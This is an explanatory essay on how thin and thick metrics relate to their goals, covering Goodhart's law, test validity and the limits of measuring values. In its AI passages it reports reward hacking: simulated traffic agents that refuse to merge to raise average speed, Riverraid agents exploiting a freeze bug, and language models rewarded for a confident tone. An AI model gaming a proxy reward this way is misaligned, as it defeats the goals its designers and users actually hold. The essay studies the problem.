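# Thick and Thin Metrics and the Gap Between a Measure and Its Goal

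## What does it mean to call a metric thick or thin?

A metric is a measure that people use to judge, reward or steer something, usually because what they care about is hard to observe directly. For example, test scores stand in for learning, citation counts for good research, and survival rates for good medicine. People judged by metrics have long complained that the numbers can improve when what they stand for doesn't. A common explanation is that the metric is too thin, meaning that it reflects too little of what people want. The natural remedy is a thicker metric, which reflects more of it. How much this helps when someone is determined to score well depends on a few distinctions that people blur in everyday talk about metrics.

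A school district's goal might be for its children to read well. Its staff can't sit beside every child, so they give a forty-question reading test every May and rank the schools by average score. The score is the metric, and it is also a proxy, meaning a quantity that stands in for the goal. A head teacher whose budget depends on the ranking will look for ways to raise the score, which makes her an optimizer. An optimizer is anything that pushes a metric up, such as a person, an organisation, a selection process or an AI system. Optimization pressure is how widely and how hard the optimizer searches.

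Some of the ways she finds to raise scores will be good for the children. If her teachers spend more time on vocabulary, both scores and reading improve. But she can also drill the question format for two months, or move the weakest readers into a category that doesn't sit the test. Gaming means raising the metric by a route that does not serve the goal. It is possible because of the gap, which is the set of reachable situations that the metric and the goal rank differently. If a spring of practice papers produces higher scores in May but a spring of whole books produces better readers, the choice between them lies in the gap. Situations that nobody can bring about are not part of it. If the test company really does keep its questions secret, the district needn't worry about a school full of children who have memorised the answers. A gap can also do no harm for years, as long as nobody has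 a reason to look for it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual name for what happens once somebody does have a reason. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was concerned with patterns in past data. A policymaker notices that two quantities have moved together, tries to control one by changing the other, and finds that they no longer move together. The school district is in the same position. In the years when the test had no consequences, high scores and good reading went together. The district saw this and based a ranking on the scores, which gave head teachers a motive to do things that break the pattern.

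The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the spread of audit through British universities, in which she passed on a formulation by Keith Hoskin from the year before. It extends Goodhart's point from monetary statistics to any measure and any target, but drops his hedge that a regularity "will tend to" collapse. Strathern's own example makes a claim about degree, which is much easier to defend: the more an examination result becomes an expectation, the worse it gets at telling one candidate from another.

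Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, arrived at a similar law independently. In his 1976 wording, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence covers only the loss of information, while Campbell's also covers damage to the activity being measured. Campbell thought school achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teachers are teaching normally and aiming at general competence, but that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching as well. The district in the example then no longer knows how well its children read, and the children may also read worse than they would have with no ranking.

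Later writers count four separate effects under Goodhart's name, but none of the wordings above mentions what the measure is made of. Taken literally, they apply to both a crude pass rate and a careful two-day assessment of every child. The difference between the two presumably matters at least a little, and we describe it by calling the pass rate "thin" and the assessment "thick".

### Where the words come from

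The terms "thick" and "thin" come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who applied them to descriptions of what people do. Geertz (1973) made them famous among anthropologists in *The Interpretation of Cultures*. Ryle imagines two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. A camera would record the same movement each time, and "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" is the thin description of all three. A thick description states what each boy is up to. The winker, for instance, is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in an existing code, without the others noticing.

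Geertz stresses that moving an eyelid on purpose where such a code exists and winking are the same act. The code and the situation make it a wink, so a slow-motion film of the eyelid would be very detailed and still thin. Geertz's field notes record a story from the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen. Under an old trade pact, he went with armed men of an allied tribe, seized the raiders' flock, and negotiated damages of five hundred sheep. The French garrison saw a man coming in from rebel country with a lot of sheep, decided he was a spy, jailed him, and took the animals. A count of the sheep would have been accurate at every stage, but it would not have shown why Cohen had them.

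The historian Theodore Porter applied Geertz's vocabulary to numbers. In *Funny Numbers*, Porter (2012) uses "thin description" for a preference he finds throughout the modern social sciences, which in his view have little patience with historical and cultural depth. He adds the term "thin prescription", which is closer to what a metric does, for judging a person or an institution by a few numbers or, ideally, by one. In his account, thin description only makes it possible to manipulate a figure, because it leaves out differences that matter, while thin prescription gives people a motive to do so, because they now gain or lose by the figure. His archetype is the testing of American schools, whose greatest impact, he argues, has been to make schools rebuild the curriculum around the tests.

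The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes much the same property in terms of context. Nguyen (2024), in *The Limits of Data*, argues that any method for collecting data on a large scale filters out what only people close to a case can see, and that a metric made from such data inherits the filter. (His better-known idea of "value capture", set out in Nguyen's *Value Capture*, concerns people who let the simplified version take over their own reasoning.)

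No field has a settled technical meaning for "thick metric". A workable definition, consistent with Porter and Nguyen, is that a metric is thick to the extent that it reflects what the goal depends on and how those parts combine, and thin to the extent that it doesn't. Reading, for example, depends on turning letters into words and on understanding what the words mean together. A test of how fast a child reads aloud leaves out understanding. A test that scores both abilities and adds the marks covers both parts but combines them wrongly, because a child who pronounces every word and understands nothing gets half marks but cannot read in the sense the district cares about. Thickness is also relative to a goal, so the read-aloud test is a thin measure of reading but a fairly thick measure of fluency.

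Ethics uses these terms differently. There, a thin concept such as "good" or "right" only evaluates, while a thick concept such as "cruel" both describes and evaluates. A thin metric is close to the opposite of a thin concept because it only describes. For example, a score of thirty-one questions out of forty is not a judgement of worth until somebody decides to treat it as one.

### Why institutions want thin metrics

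Nguyen argues that institutions keep choosing thin metrics because their thinness makes them useful. As a teacher, he gives every student essay both written comments and a letter grade. In the comments, he can respond to what each student was trying to do, judging one paper on its originality and another on how precisely it explains Aristotle. He can also write things that make sense only to someone who sat through the same classes. The grade leaves all of this out but, unlike the comments, it can be averaged. A registrar can combine it with thirty other grades, and a law school that has never heard of Nguyen can compare the average with one from another university.

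Nguyen borrows Porter's definition of information as "communication with people who are unknown to one another". The further away the users are and the less they share, the more context a number has to lose before they can all use it. Nguyen also takes from Porter an older example, the measurement of land, which Porter takes from the Polish economist Witold Kula. A "hide" was the amount of land it took to support an average family. To assess one, an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the river, the deer in the woods and how they all fared in a dry year. For feeding people, a hide is a much thicker measure than an acre. But an official in a distant capital can't check a hide, and societies tended to switch to acres as they moved from local government to large central bureaucracies.

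Making a metric repeatable also means leaving out context. A blood alcohol limit of 0.08% is an imperfect guide to who is too drunk to drive, because some people are impaired below it and others only well above it. But anyone with a breathalyzer gets about the same reading, and no procedure for judging impairment itself is as repeatable. Even when an institution tries to collect context, it tends to lose it as reports move up to senior administrators. Nguyen's grading system has a box where he can type any notes he likes, but the software adds up only the grades, so very little of what he types reaches those administrators. Recording more information may therefore not be enough to fix a metric.

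David Zeitlyn (2026), in *American Anthropologist*, defends thin description as a necessary counterpart to thick description, partly because it allows communities with different outlooks to coordinate joint work. Problems arise when people use a number for a purpose it wasn't made for. The historian Dan Bouk gives an example in *Making Up Numbers* (2023). Around 1960, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company and demanded the firm's copies of the forms it had sent to the Census Bureau. The Supreme Court backed the Commission in 1961. By October 1962, a new law had made such copies confidential. The Secretary of Commerce had argued for the law partly on the ground that the figures were unfit for judging any single company. Junior staff had estimated them before the real accounts were ready, using the Bureau's definitions instead of the firm's.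 The same estimates were good enough for national statistics when added up across firms.

Thin numbers are convenient because they are portable, but Porter's historical work is about why people came to demand them. *Trust in Numbers* (1995) traces quantitative rigour to political and social pressures rather than to something inherent in science. Porter connects the habit of deciding by calculation with a political culture that distrusts elites and even, in a way, experts. A rule that anyone can apply leaves less room for favouritism. Nguyen gives an example from the sociologist Jennifer Lena. When Congress suspected nepotism in the arts grants of the National Endowment for the Arts, it imposed ticket sales as a standard, which needed no expert knowledge to apply. Ticket sales are a terrible measure of art, but they are hard for a panel to bend in favour of its friends. Porter grants more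 generally that thin prescription arose to block special pleading, as when an experimenter with a disappointing result starts explaining why certain patients shouldn't count.

It prevents some kinds of pleading and encourages others. Porter's main case is the nineteenth-century lunatic asylum, which governments and donors judged largely by its cure rate. American asylums reported very high cure rates in the 1830s and after, and in Massachusetts the rate for recent cases briefly passed 90%. By the end of the century, some of the largest institutions reported rates below 20%. Pliny Earle, who ran the asylum at Northampton, Massachusetts, reexamined the old reports in 1877 to find out what had happened. He found that Samuel Woodward, the early superintendent at Worcester, had divided his cures by the number of patients discharged, leaving out those who died in the asylum. If a hypothetical asylum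 admits 100 people, and 45 recover, 5 leave unrecovered, 20 die and 30 are still there, the cure rate is 45% of admissions but 90% of discharges. Earle also found that hardly any asylum corrected its figures for relapses. One patient at an asylum he had once run was admitted 59 times in 29 years and discharged as "recovered" 46 times.

Not all of this was gaming. The superintendents had a real argument for reporting recent cases separately, since judges kept sending them people whom years of neglect had put beyond help, some of them close to death. The figures also don't show how much of the long decline came from honest counting and how much from sicker patients. A single percentage hid all these differences from readers. Reformers, led by the French from the late 1860s, tried to make the rates comparable. They wanted uniform disease categories, an agreed test of recovery and an agreed denominator,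 along with each patient's age, education, occupation and whether they came from town or country. A fair comparison of cure rates thus needed much of the context that the cure rate had left out. The effort failed, partly because asylum directors didn't control whom they admitted or discharged, and partly because the Franco-Prussian War cut the French doctors off from their Prussian colleagues.

Porter sees the same difficulty in modern contracting and public management, which he describes as a problem of who knows what. People close to the work know things that a central office can't, which is an old argument of Friedrich Hayek's for leaving decisions to them. So the office sets a broad numerical goal, pays for results, and lets the local people find the means. But they also know the accounts better than the office does, and manipulating the accounts may be the easiest way to produce a good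 number. The office could try to prevent this by specifying everything in detail, but then it would lose the benefit of their local knowledge, which was its reason for delegating. A thicker metric is an attempt at a compromise, with enough of the goal in the number to make cheating difficult but little enough that an outsider can still understand it.

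## What makes one metric capture more of a goal than another?

A school district that wants a thicker reading test can do four things. It can test more of the skills that reading depends on, or change how it combines the marks for those skills. It can replace questions that good readers merely tend to get right with questions that require good reading to answer. And it can check that scores mean the same thing in another school, or in a year when teachers know the format by heart. A test can improve in one respect and get worse in another, so it isn't always clear which of two metrics is thicker.

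Psychologists have studied this problem for decades because they can't directly observe most of what they want to measure. They call a quality such as anxiety or reading ability a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. A thin metric can still have high construct validity. For example, the read-aloud test may have it if people interpret its scores as a measure of fluency alone.

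### Covering what the goal depends on

A metric has better coverage when it records more of the things the goal depends on. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls poor coverage "construct underrepresentation", meaning that an assessment leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Adding more questions alone doesn't fix this. A reading test with forty vocabulary questions measures vocabulary more precisely than one with ten, but it leaves out just as much of reading. Messick recommends that test designers start from a theory of the skill, or from a study of what people who use it actually do, and choose tasks by how much they matter in practice.

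Messick pairs this fault with a second one, "construct-irrelevant variance", in which scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can lower or raise scores. If a history test uses difficult prose, a pupil who knows the history but reads badly will get a low mark. A musician who has already practised the piece in a sight-reading exam will get a high mark. Messick holds that both faults affect every assessment.

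Making a test cover more of a skill can also make the score depend more on things other than that skill. Suppose a teacher replaces a page of sums with a realistic problem about the budget for a school trip. The test now covers the use of arithmetic in practice, but it also depends on how well a child reads the problem. Messick warns that realistic tasks need particular care here, because people cope with a complicated setting by picking up clues in it, and those clues may be irrelevant to the skill. Each irrelevant influence also gives an optimizer another way to raise the score without improving the skill.

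People also disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill at explaining mathematics arguably contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader aim in the standards of the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics that includes communicating mathematical ideas. So a district can't tell whether its metric is contaminated until it has decided which of these is its goal.

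### Combining the parts as the goal does

A metric can include everything the goal depends on, and nothing else, and still fail completely. Suppose a school has 10 hours to divide between reading and reasoning lessons. Its pupils start at zero in both skills, and each hour adds either 1.1 points to their reading or 1 point to their reasoning. The true value of their education is the square root of the product of the two scores, so a pupil with none of one skill gets nothing from the other. The metric is the sum of the two scores. The school maximizes this sum by spending all 10 hours on reading, which gives a score of 11 and an education with a true value of zero.

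If the school gives *h* hours to reading, the metric is 10 + 0.1*h* and the true value is √(1.1*h* × (10 − *h*)).

| Hours of reading | Hours of reasoning | Metric (sum) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.2 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 5.24 |
| 8 | 2 | 10.8 | 4.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.9 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 0 | 11.0 | 0 |

Each hour that the school moves from reasoning to reading raises the sum by 0.1, so a school that maximizes the sum moves all of them, scores 11, and produces a true value of 0. The even split gives the highest true value, about 5.24, but its sum is lower than that of nine hours of reading and one of reasoning. The sum and the true value rise together up to five hours of reading, so a school that began with too little reading would see its scores go up alongside real progress and might well conclude that the metric works. If it kept maximizing the sum,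 it would end up teaching only reading, as it would with a test of reading alone, even though its metric includes both subjects.

Changing the weights doesn't help. Any weighted sum of the two scores changes by a fixed amount for each hour moved, so its maximum is always at one end of the table, except when the weights are exactly 1 for reading and 1.1 for reasoning and every split scores the same. The school needs a different form of metric. If it counts only the lower of the two scores, its best choice is about 4.8 hours of reading and 5.2 of reasoning, and the true value again rounds to 5.24. It could also keep the sum but require at least 4 points in each subject. It would then choose six hours of reading and four of reasoning, for a true value of about 5.14.

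Both repairs rely on knowing that one subject can't substitute for another. When the goal is a total, such as the number of meals a charity delivers across two towns, a sum is the right form for the metric, and adding a minimum for each town could only make it worse.

Messick calls this property structural fidelity. Ideally, a test should combine its parts based on knowledge of how the underlying processes combine. He found that even careful people overlook this. For example, a colleague listed seven assumptions that need evidence before a college uses a test to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus. None dealt with the total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Messick suggests that requiring a minimum score for each prerequisite skill might place students better.

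### Responding to causes and not to companions

Some things correlate with a goal without helping to cause it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. The students are then likely to ask questions that get in the way of learning. Attendance has the same weakness, since students who come because of an attendance rule may sleep through class or disrupt it.

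A metric that only correlates with a goal can still predict it well. Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* illustrates this with two consecutive statistics courses at Carnegie Mellon University. Grades in the first course, along with a survey of how much students like statistics, can be used to predict grades in the second without knowing what causes what. Raising grades in the second course, however, requires knowing the causes. What students learn in the first course helps them in the second, while more generous marking raises their first-course grades without preparing them any better.

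Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They contrast this with a validity theory that focuses on evidence, meaning and correlation, and they want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores. Their definition excludes measures that correlate with an attribute without being caused by it. For example, if rich districts have both better readers and newer buildings, the age of a school's roof predicts reading scores, but it isn't a valid measure of reading because how well children read doesn't affect it.

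Manheim cites this account but worries about causation in the opposite direction, from what is measured to the goal. In Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the attribute produces the score, as reading ability produces marks on a test. Manheim writes about incentives and warns against rewarding things that don't produce the goal. Time spent reading, by contrast, does help to produce good readers.

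Neither kind of causal link is enough to stop an optimizer from raising the metric without improving the goal. Reading ability raises test scores, but so does a stolen copy of the test, and the two conditions in the definition don't exclude a second cause. Reading for an hour a day makes children better readers, but if the school rewards logged hours, a child can sit for an hour with a book open and not read it. Anyone who wants to use a metric to guide decisions has to check which available ways of raising it also improve the goal. A metric is thicker in this respect when the ways of raising it without improving the goal are few and hard to find.

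### Staying valid in new conditions

The last property is that scores keep their meaning outside the conditions in which somebody checked them. Messick calls this generalizability, and it covers other tasks, groups of people, settings, occasions and markers. It often conflicts with depth. An assessor who watches a pupil work on one science project for two days learns a lot about how the pupil handles that project, but she learns less about the pupil's ability in science generally than she would from twenty short tasks, because two days leave no time for a second project. The long assessment is thicker in depth but thinner in generalizability.

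Messick also argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, because a score depends on the test takers and the context as well as on the questions. He therefore calls validity "an evolving property." If a district shows that its reading test is valid, it has shown this only for certain children who prepared in a certain way. The test may not be valid under new conditions, and the change that matters most for a metric is when people start to gain or lose by the result.

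### Kinds of proxy and kinds of error

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a similar list in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper on when maximizing a proxy does harm. Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from the true value. A subset proxy depends on only some of the features that matter, as when step count stands in for health. A proxy can also use all the right features but combine them more simply. For example, people may settle for *x* + *y* when the true value is α*x* + β*y* and nobody knows the weights α and β. A correlated proxy fails to track causes, because it uses other features that somebody believes move with the ones that matter.

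For AI systems, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the errors that people make when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. They explain the three types with road traffic:

- **Misweighting:** the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. A city that wants short commutes and low emissions might penalize hard acceleration too lightly.
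- **Ontological:** the reward uses different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of average commute time as a measure of congestion.
- **Scope:** the reward covers only part of the relevant area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

A change that raises the average speed of traffic can also lengthen the average commute, even though the two metrics seem equivalent. Pan and colleagues showed this in a simulation where cars join a highway from a ramp. A neural network controlled some of the cars and was rewarded for the average speed of all of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the ramp and never merged. The average speed rose because the drivers on the highway, who greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer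 had to brake for merging cars. The average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks. With five of these rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. Those five were three of the four ontological errors, the only scope error, and one of the four misweightings. Nine handmade examples can't show that wrong weights are a mild fault. One of the apparently harmless misweightings was in the Atari game Riverraid, where the reward penalized jerky flying too lightly. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on such a reward for longer, instead of using a bigger network, the true reward rose and then fell.

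The two lists don't match neatly. One of the nine rewards, in a simulation of pandemic policy, left out political cost. In Neth's terms that is a subset proxy, but Pan and colleagues class it as ontological. Monitoring only the highways is a failure of coverage and also a failure to hold in new conditions, because highway speeds may be a fair guide to a city's traffic until somebody has a reason to move cars off the highways. The lists are useful for checking a proposed metric for faults, but a fault can belong under more than one heading.

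### How to test for thickness

A district with a perfect measure of reading could check its test against that measure. Psychologists rarely have a perfect measure, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to check a test without one. The tester writes down how current theory predicts the construct relates to other things, then checks whether the scores match those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of predictions a nomological network ("nomological" comes from the Greek for "law").

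Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible. A measure of ambition should correlate somewhat with these, so the test more likely measures anxiety.

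A metric can become more trusted than the standard people first used to judge it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. But different observers read the same value from a thermometer, and it gave nearly constant melting points for the same material. Touch was not that consistent, so people no longer use it to correct thermometers.

A metric captures a goal to some degree, and that degree is often vague. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two scores have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that takes some creativity to solve,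 then tentatively at least 36% of its reliable variation reflects creativity. The true share would be between 36% and 84%.

Different checks suit different properties. To find irrelevant influences, a tester can watch people take the test. If pupils lose marks in mathematics because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics. By watching people take a US Navy aptitude test, one researcher discovered that it drew on two separate abilities. To judge how a metric combines different skills, the tester needs cases with uneven profiles, such as a child who decodes words perfectly but understands little, because children who are equally good at everything come out in much the same order under almost any formula. To check for causes, the tester has to change something. Cronbach and Meehl report a distinction between coaching that raises both a pupil's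 score and his schoolwork and coaching that raises only the score. In the first case, the test is responding to the right thing, while in the second it is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

These checks are rare in practice. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so that nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. Most school rankings and sales targets have presumably been checked even less.

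### Why a good result may not last

Even a metric that passes every check may fail once rewards depend on it. The data for the checks usually come from people who had no reason to look for the gap between the metric and its goal, so the gap may not appear in the data.

A formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this precise. The paper deals with language models whose developers train them to produce answers that score well on a reward, which they have estimated from people's preferences. It writes the reward as

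*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

where *q* is how likely the answer is to be truly acceptable and *s* is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, such as a confident tone. The number α, between 0 and 1, says how much of the reward is genuine. Now suppose that in the data *s* equals *q* for every answer, because the writers who sounded confident were the ones who knew what they were talking about. Then *r* equals *q* whatever α is. The reward predicts acceptability perfectly, and no amount of checking on those data can reveal whether α is 1 or 0.1.

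The difference appears when we optimize *r*. If α = 0.6 and a change to an answer lowers *q* by 0.2 and raises *s* by 0.5, the reward changes by −0.12 + 0.20 = 0.08, so training favours the worse answer. The paper gives its own small example, in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the faulty reward and the true one in their simulations, both very early in training and when the faulty reward was highest. In most cases, the correlation was clearly positive at both points, though lower at the second, yet the true reward still got worse. The exception was the merging cars, where the correlation was negative, so a simple check would have revealed the problem. Checking with a weak optimizer can also mislead. Anyone who had tested average speed with only the small networks would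 have seen cars merging sensibly.

A tester can learn something about how people will game a metric by including the incentive in the trial. Psychologists have given people the same questionnaire under two instructions, to tell the truth or to look good to an employer, and Cronbach and Meehl treat a large difference in scores as a limit on what can be learned from the test. But such a trial reveals only the tricks that its subjects think of in the time they have. Head teachers whose budgets depend on a ranking have years to find tricks, and they can copy one another. Even without gaming, scores can lose some of their meaning when people select the highest ones, which is a separate statistical effect.

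Prior testing still has some value. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, training on a proxy reward still served the goal when the proxy and true rewards were very highly correlated, and pairs with negative correlations did worst. A metric that looks plainly wrong can also work. In Riverraid, a player scores points by shooting enemies, but Pan and colleagues rewarded their agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The larger networks flew more skilfully, survived far longer and picked up points by passing checkpoints, so their game scores rose too. A few agents, though, found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, where it can stay alive indefinitely without firing.

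## Can a complex value be written down as a metric at all?

Every way of thickening a reading test assumes that somebody can say what reading depends on. Suppose the district also wants less cruelty among its pupils. It could count punches, complaints and days that children stay home upset, and add another count whenever it notices something missing. Some philosophers hold that nobody could finish such a list, because cruel acts have nothing in common that a person could pick out without seeing what is bad about them. If they are right, a metric of cruelty built from such counts will always differ from the goal in some cases.

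### Concepts that describe and judge at once

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for ethical ideas such as courage, treachery and brutality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* quotes his description of them as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Calling an act cruel gives a reason against it, but whether the word applies also depends on what happened.

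The obvious way to measure such a concept is to split it into a description and a judgment. If "cruel" means "causes deep suffering, and is bad for doing so", the district can measure suffering and leave the judgment to whoever reads the number. *From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) discusses two counterexamples to this definition from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they weren't normally being cruel. And someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be very cruel even if she never feels obvious pain.

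John McDowell argued in 1981 that no non-evaluative description, however careful, can capture what an evaluative word applies to. He imagines an outsider who doesn't share a community's moral concerns and makes no attempt to understand them. If a word such as "chaste" were a plain description with approval attached, the outsider could learn the description and predict which new acts the community would call chaste. McDowell thinks the outsider couldn't do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls the conclusion "shapelessness", meaning that the things an evaluative word applies to share no real similarity that anyone could grasp in non-evaluative terms.

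### What this would imply for a metric

A metric built only from descriptive features resembles McDowell's outsider, since a clerk or a computer can count punches with no idea why punching matters. Applied to the district, the argument runs as follows:

1. The goal is fewer cruel acts, and which acts are cruel depends on a concept that both describes and judges.
2. A descriptive metric scores acts by features that people can record without judging them, such as blows, injuries and words spoken.
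3. To match the goal everywhere, the metric must classify new acts correctly, including kinds of act that nobody has thought of yet.
4. Nobody can do this from descriptive features alone, because only someone who grasps what is bad about cruelty can see what cruel acts have in common.
5. So there are acts on which the metric and the goal disagree.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. The evidence for it is largely that people have failed to state a descriptive pattern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of "cruel". But a pattern can exist before anyone can state it. "Water" and "H2O" pick out the same stuff, and people discovered this through chemistry, not by studying the word. A descriptive pattern might match "cruel" in the same way, and that would be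 enough for a metric designer.

McDowell also accepts that moral differences depend on other differences, so two acts that are alike in every non-moral respect can't differ in cruelty. For any finite set of acts, one could therefore write a list that describes each act in full non-moral detail and correctly marks it as cruel or not. That list would be useless for the next act. Shapelessness is therefore compatible with a correct score for every act, but it rules out finding the scores by extending a pattern in the recorded features.

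The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because people may lack the means or a reason to commit the acts that the metric gets wrong. Some goals, such as delivering meals, aren't thick in this sense. But if a school punishes pupils based on how many punches and insults it counts, the argument gives a reason to expect trouble from new forms of cruelty that share no recorded feature with punches or insults, such as leaving one child out of everything.

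### Breaking the concept into smaller judgements

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can tell what falls under an important thick concept without making some evaluations, but they deny that this makes the concept an indivisible blend of description and evaluation. In their view, McDowell and Williams considered only analyses in which the description alone determines what the concept applies to, and overlooked two other kinds.

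In one kind of concept, the description limits what the concept can apply to, and the rest of its meaning is evaluative. To call a distribution just is roughly to say that it is good because of some property it has as a distribution, without saying which property. An egalitarian thinks the property is equality, and someone who believes in desert thinks it is proportion to merit, but they are disagreeing about the same concept. Neither can call helping a stranger "just" in this sense, because helping a stranger isn't a distribution.

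The other kind includes a further evaluation in its description. A courageous act involves accepting harm, or a risk of it, for goods that outweigh the harm. By this standard the Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous, while a man who risks his life to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. Cruelty involves causing some evil, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons don't meet this definition, but the person who ruins a young talent does, if wasted talent is an evil or the loss of a great good.

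Their example is nepotism. Suppose we could measure how much more a mother cares about her own child's happiness than about a stranger's, and found that she cares 20 times as much. She is nepotistic if her child's happiness really has 10 times as much value from her point of view, but not if it has 30 times as much. So the designer of a nepotism metric has to include a moral judgement about the right ratio as well as a measurement of how much she cares.

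Elstein and Hurka's view is more encouraging for metrics than McDowell's. They hold that some property always determines what falls under a given thick concept. Someone who had answered the moral questions correctly could presumably write that property down and try to measure it. But Elstein and Hurka also point out that their analysis would survive if "good" could not be put into rules, because "cruel" would then have the same difficulty. So a metric depends less on whether "cruel" can be broken into parts than on whether anyone can state what makes things good.

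### Using human judgement as an input

The argument applies only to metrics built entirely from descriptive features. The district could instead average the ratings of three teachers who read each incident report and score the incident's cruelty from 0 to 10. The second step of the argument would then be false. Elstein and Hurka's analyses suggest where judges are needed. For courage, for example, records could show what a pupil risked and what she hoped to achieve, and the teachers would decide whether the goal was worth the risk.

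This is a good reply to the philosophical argument, but the average rating is another proxy for the goal, although probably a thicker one. The teachers rate reports, and whoever writes the reports can change the ratings without changing how the children behave. Teachers also get tired, have favourites and miss things.

Judgement is also hard to use on a large scale. Nguyen can follow the rule "exercise every day until I get that pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling" because he recognises the feeling. An institution can't write that rule into a policy for thousands of strangers to apply consistently. Since institutions want numbers that distant offices can use, they tend to replace judgement with detailed instructions. If anyone can follow those instructions without judgement, the metric is descriptive again.

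### Value capture

The argument so far has treated the goal as fixed, but living with a metric can change what people want. Nguyen calls this value capture. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer an explicit version of one of them, typically simplified, standardized or quantified. They adopt that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two Fitbit-wearing friends who refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps.

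The *US News* law school rankings, an example Nguyen takes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, illustrate the difference from gaming. Many law schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. Their administrators may have cared about those missions as much as ever and simply responded to incentives. Applicants, however, had often thought about what they wanted from a legal career when choosing a school before the rankings existed. Afterwards, most seemed to assume the aim was to get into the "best" school, as defined by the rankings.

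Some applicants had a practical reason to care, since employers look at the rankings too, so their choices alone don't show how many were captured. A case without such rewards is the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, the committee behind it published the ranking with a long report explaining that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. (They may still have wanted the prestige.)

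Value capture can close the gap between a metric and a goal by replacing the goal with the metric. If an applicant now wants only to attend the highest-ranked school, the ranking matches her goal perfectly. The ranking is no closer to what she would otherwise have wanted, but she no longer has a reason to notice. This undermines the otherwise sensible check of asking people who live with a metric whether it reflects what they care about. Asking them can also miss what Nguyen calls application capture. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she values truth and understanding, yet judge each of her papers by its citations.

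People can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone can aim for a daily step count for a few months, then ask whether her body feels better, and keep, change or drop the target. She is still judging the target by her fuller idea of health.

Nguyen accepts that value capture is often voluntary, as when people buy Fitbits for motivation, and that it is sometimes worthwhile despite its drawbacks. He objects that ready-made values tend to fit badly. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people learn which goals suit them by living with a goal for a while and noticing whether they are engaged or bored. He was miserable when he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale for rock climbs, so he began looking for elegant climbs instead and flourished. A climber whose values were captured by the scale wouldn't make that change. A thicker scale wouldn't remove the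 problem, because an institution needs the same scale for everyone. The objection is weaker for goals such as vaccination, where Nguyen himself sees the benefit of a shared target.

### Surrogation

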